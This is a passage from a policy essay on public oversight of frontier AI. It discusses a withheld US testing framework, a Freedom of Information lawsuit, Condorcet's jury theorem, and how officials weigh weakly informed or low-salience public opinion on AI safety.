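Voters had no comparable control over pre-release testing of AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government early access to the most advanced models. The government finished the framework that summer but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

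Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text of the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the government did not hand it over. In its lawsuit, the group described a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework's text, the list of "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the arrangement.

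On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they totaled 60 pages. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations.

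Some secrecy about testing is reasonable. A company that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them, and a description of tests for hacking ability might help hackers. But these reasons apply much less to the government's legal authority or the names of its partners. Without the framework's text, voters cannot tell whether it is too weak, too strict or open to political favouritism. Companies that take part presumably know at least some of the rules, so secrecy also widens the gap between what insiders know and what the public knows.

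A voluntary framework can still have considerable force. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, an American legal publication, called the government's approach a licensing system in practice, partly because officials had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The Atomic Energy Act also led to much secrecy, but Congress debated it in public and anyone could read it.

### Should weakly informed majorities guide policy?

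Most Americans who want slower AI development know little about how it works, and some of their answers to pollsters are probably nonattitudes. One defence of following them anyway comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who in 1785 studied how often a majority is right. If each of n voters, an odd number, independently has probability p of choosing the better of two options, the chance that the majority chooses it is:

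P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of voters who choose correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 90% of the time if each voter is right 52% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if each is right 48% of the time. Voters also do not judge independently, since millions may have seen the same misleading headline, as with *Time*'s "Cyberporn" story. So the theorem is a weak reason to trust the public on a technical question.

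A stronger argument for democratic input is that much of AI policy is not technical. Experts may know better than the public how likely a disaster is, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept in return for faster progress. They also stand to gain more from AI than most people do. Because experts disagree, the practical alternative to public opinion is often the judgment of companies with a financial interest in the answer.

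The philosopher Jason Brennan argued in *Against Democracy* (2016) that ignorant voters impose risks on everyone else, much as an incompetent jury does on a defendant. This is a serious objection to using a poll to settle the details of a testing law, but a weaker one to letting the public set the goal. In 1955 few Americans could explain fallout, but it was still sensible for the public to want any end to nuclear tests to bind the Soviet Union too.

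Majorities can reasonably decide which risks to accept and whom to trust, and an assembly or legislature that has studied the subject can work out how to act on those decisions. Officials should give less weight to poll results that change with small differences in wording, such as the share of people who expect extinction.

### Can officials ignore an issue of low salience?

Politicians seldom lose elections for ignoring an opinion that few people vote on. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbies are strongest on subjects voters are not following, because officials then rely on the industry for information and have little to fear from the public. AI safety fits this description well because the rules are technical, the companies know most about them, and few Americans named AI as a leading problem in 2026.

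One can also reasonably argue for paying less attention to such opinions. People have limited time, and someone who cares mainly about the cost of food may not want her representative to spend the year on AI. If she only mildly prefers slower development, a worker who depends on the industry could have a stronger claim. Officials are supposed to use their own judgment on matters that voters leave to them.

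But officials don't have permission to do whatever they want just because the public pays little attention to an issue. Many Americans in 1946 worried little about the bomb because they thought the government was dealing with it, so an official who took their calm as indifference would have misunderstood what they expected.

Officials who ignore an issue while few voters care about it also risk being surprised when more voters start to care. Most voters rarely think about Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. But as people began to connect data centers with their electricity bills, Democrats won two of the commission's five seats in 2025. They won a third in November 2026, which ended Republican control and gave Democrats a majority for the first time since 1996. The people who decide whether an AI model is safe to release work for companies and federal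 agencies, so voters cannot replace them this way.
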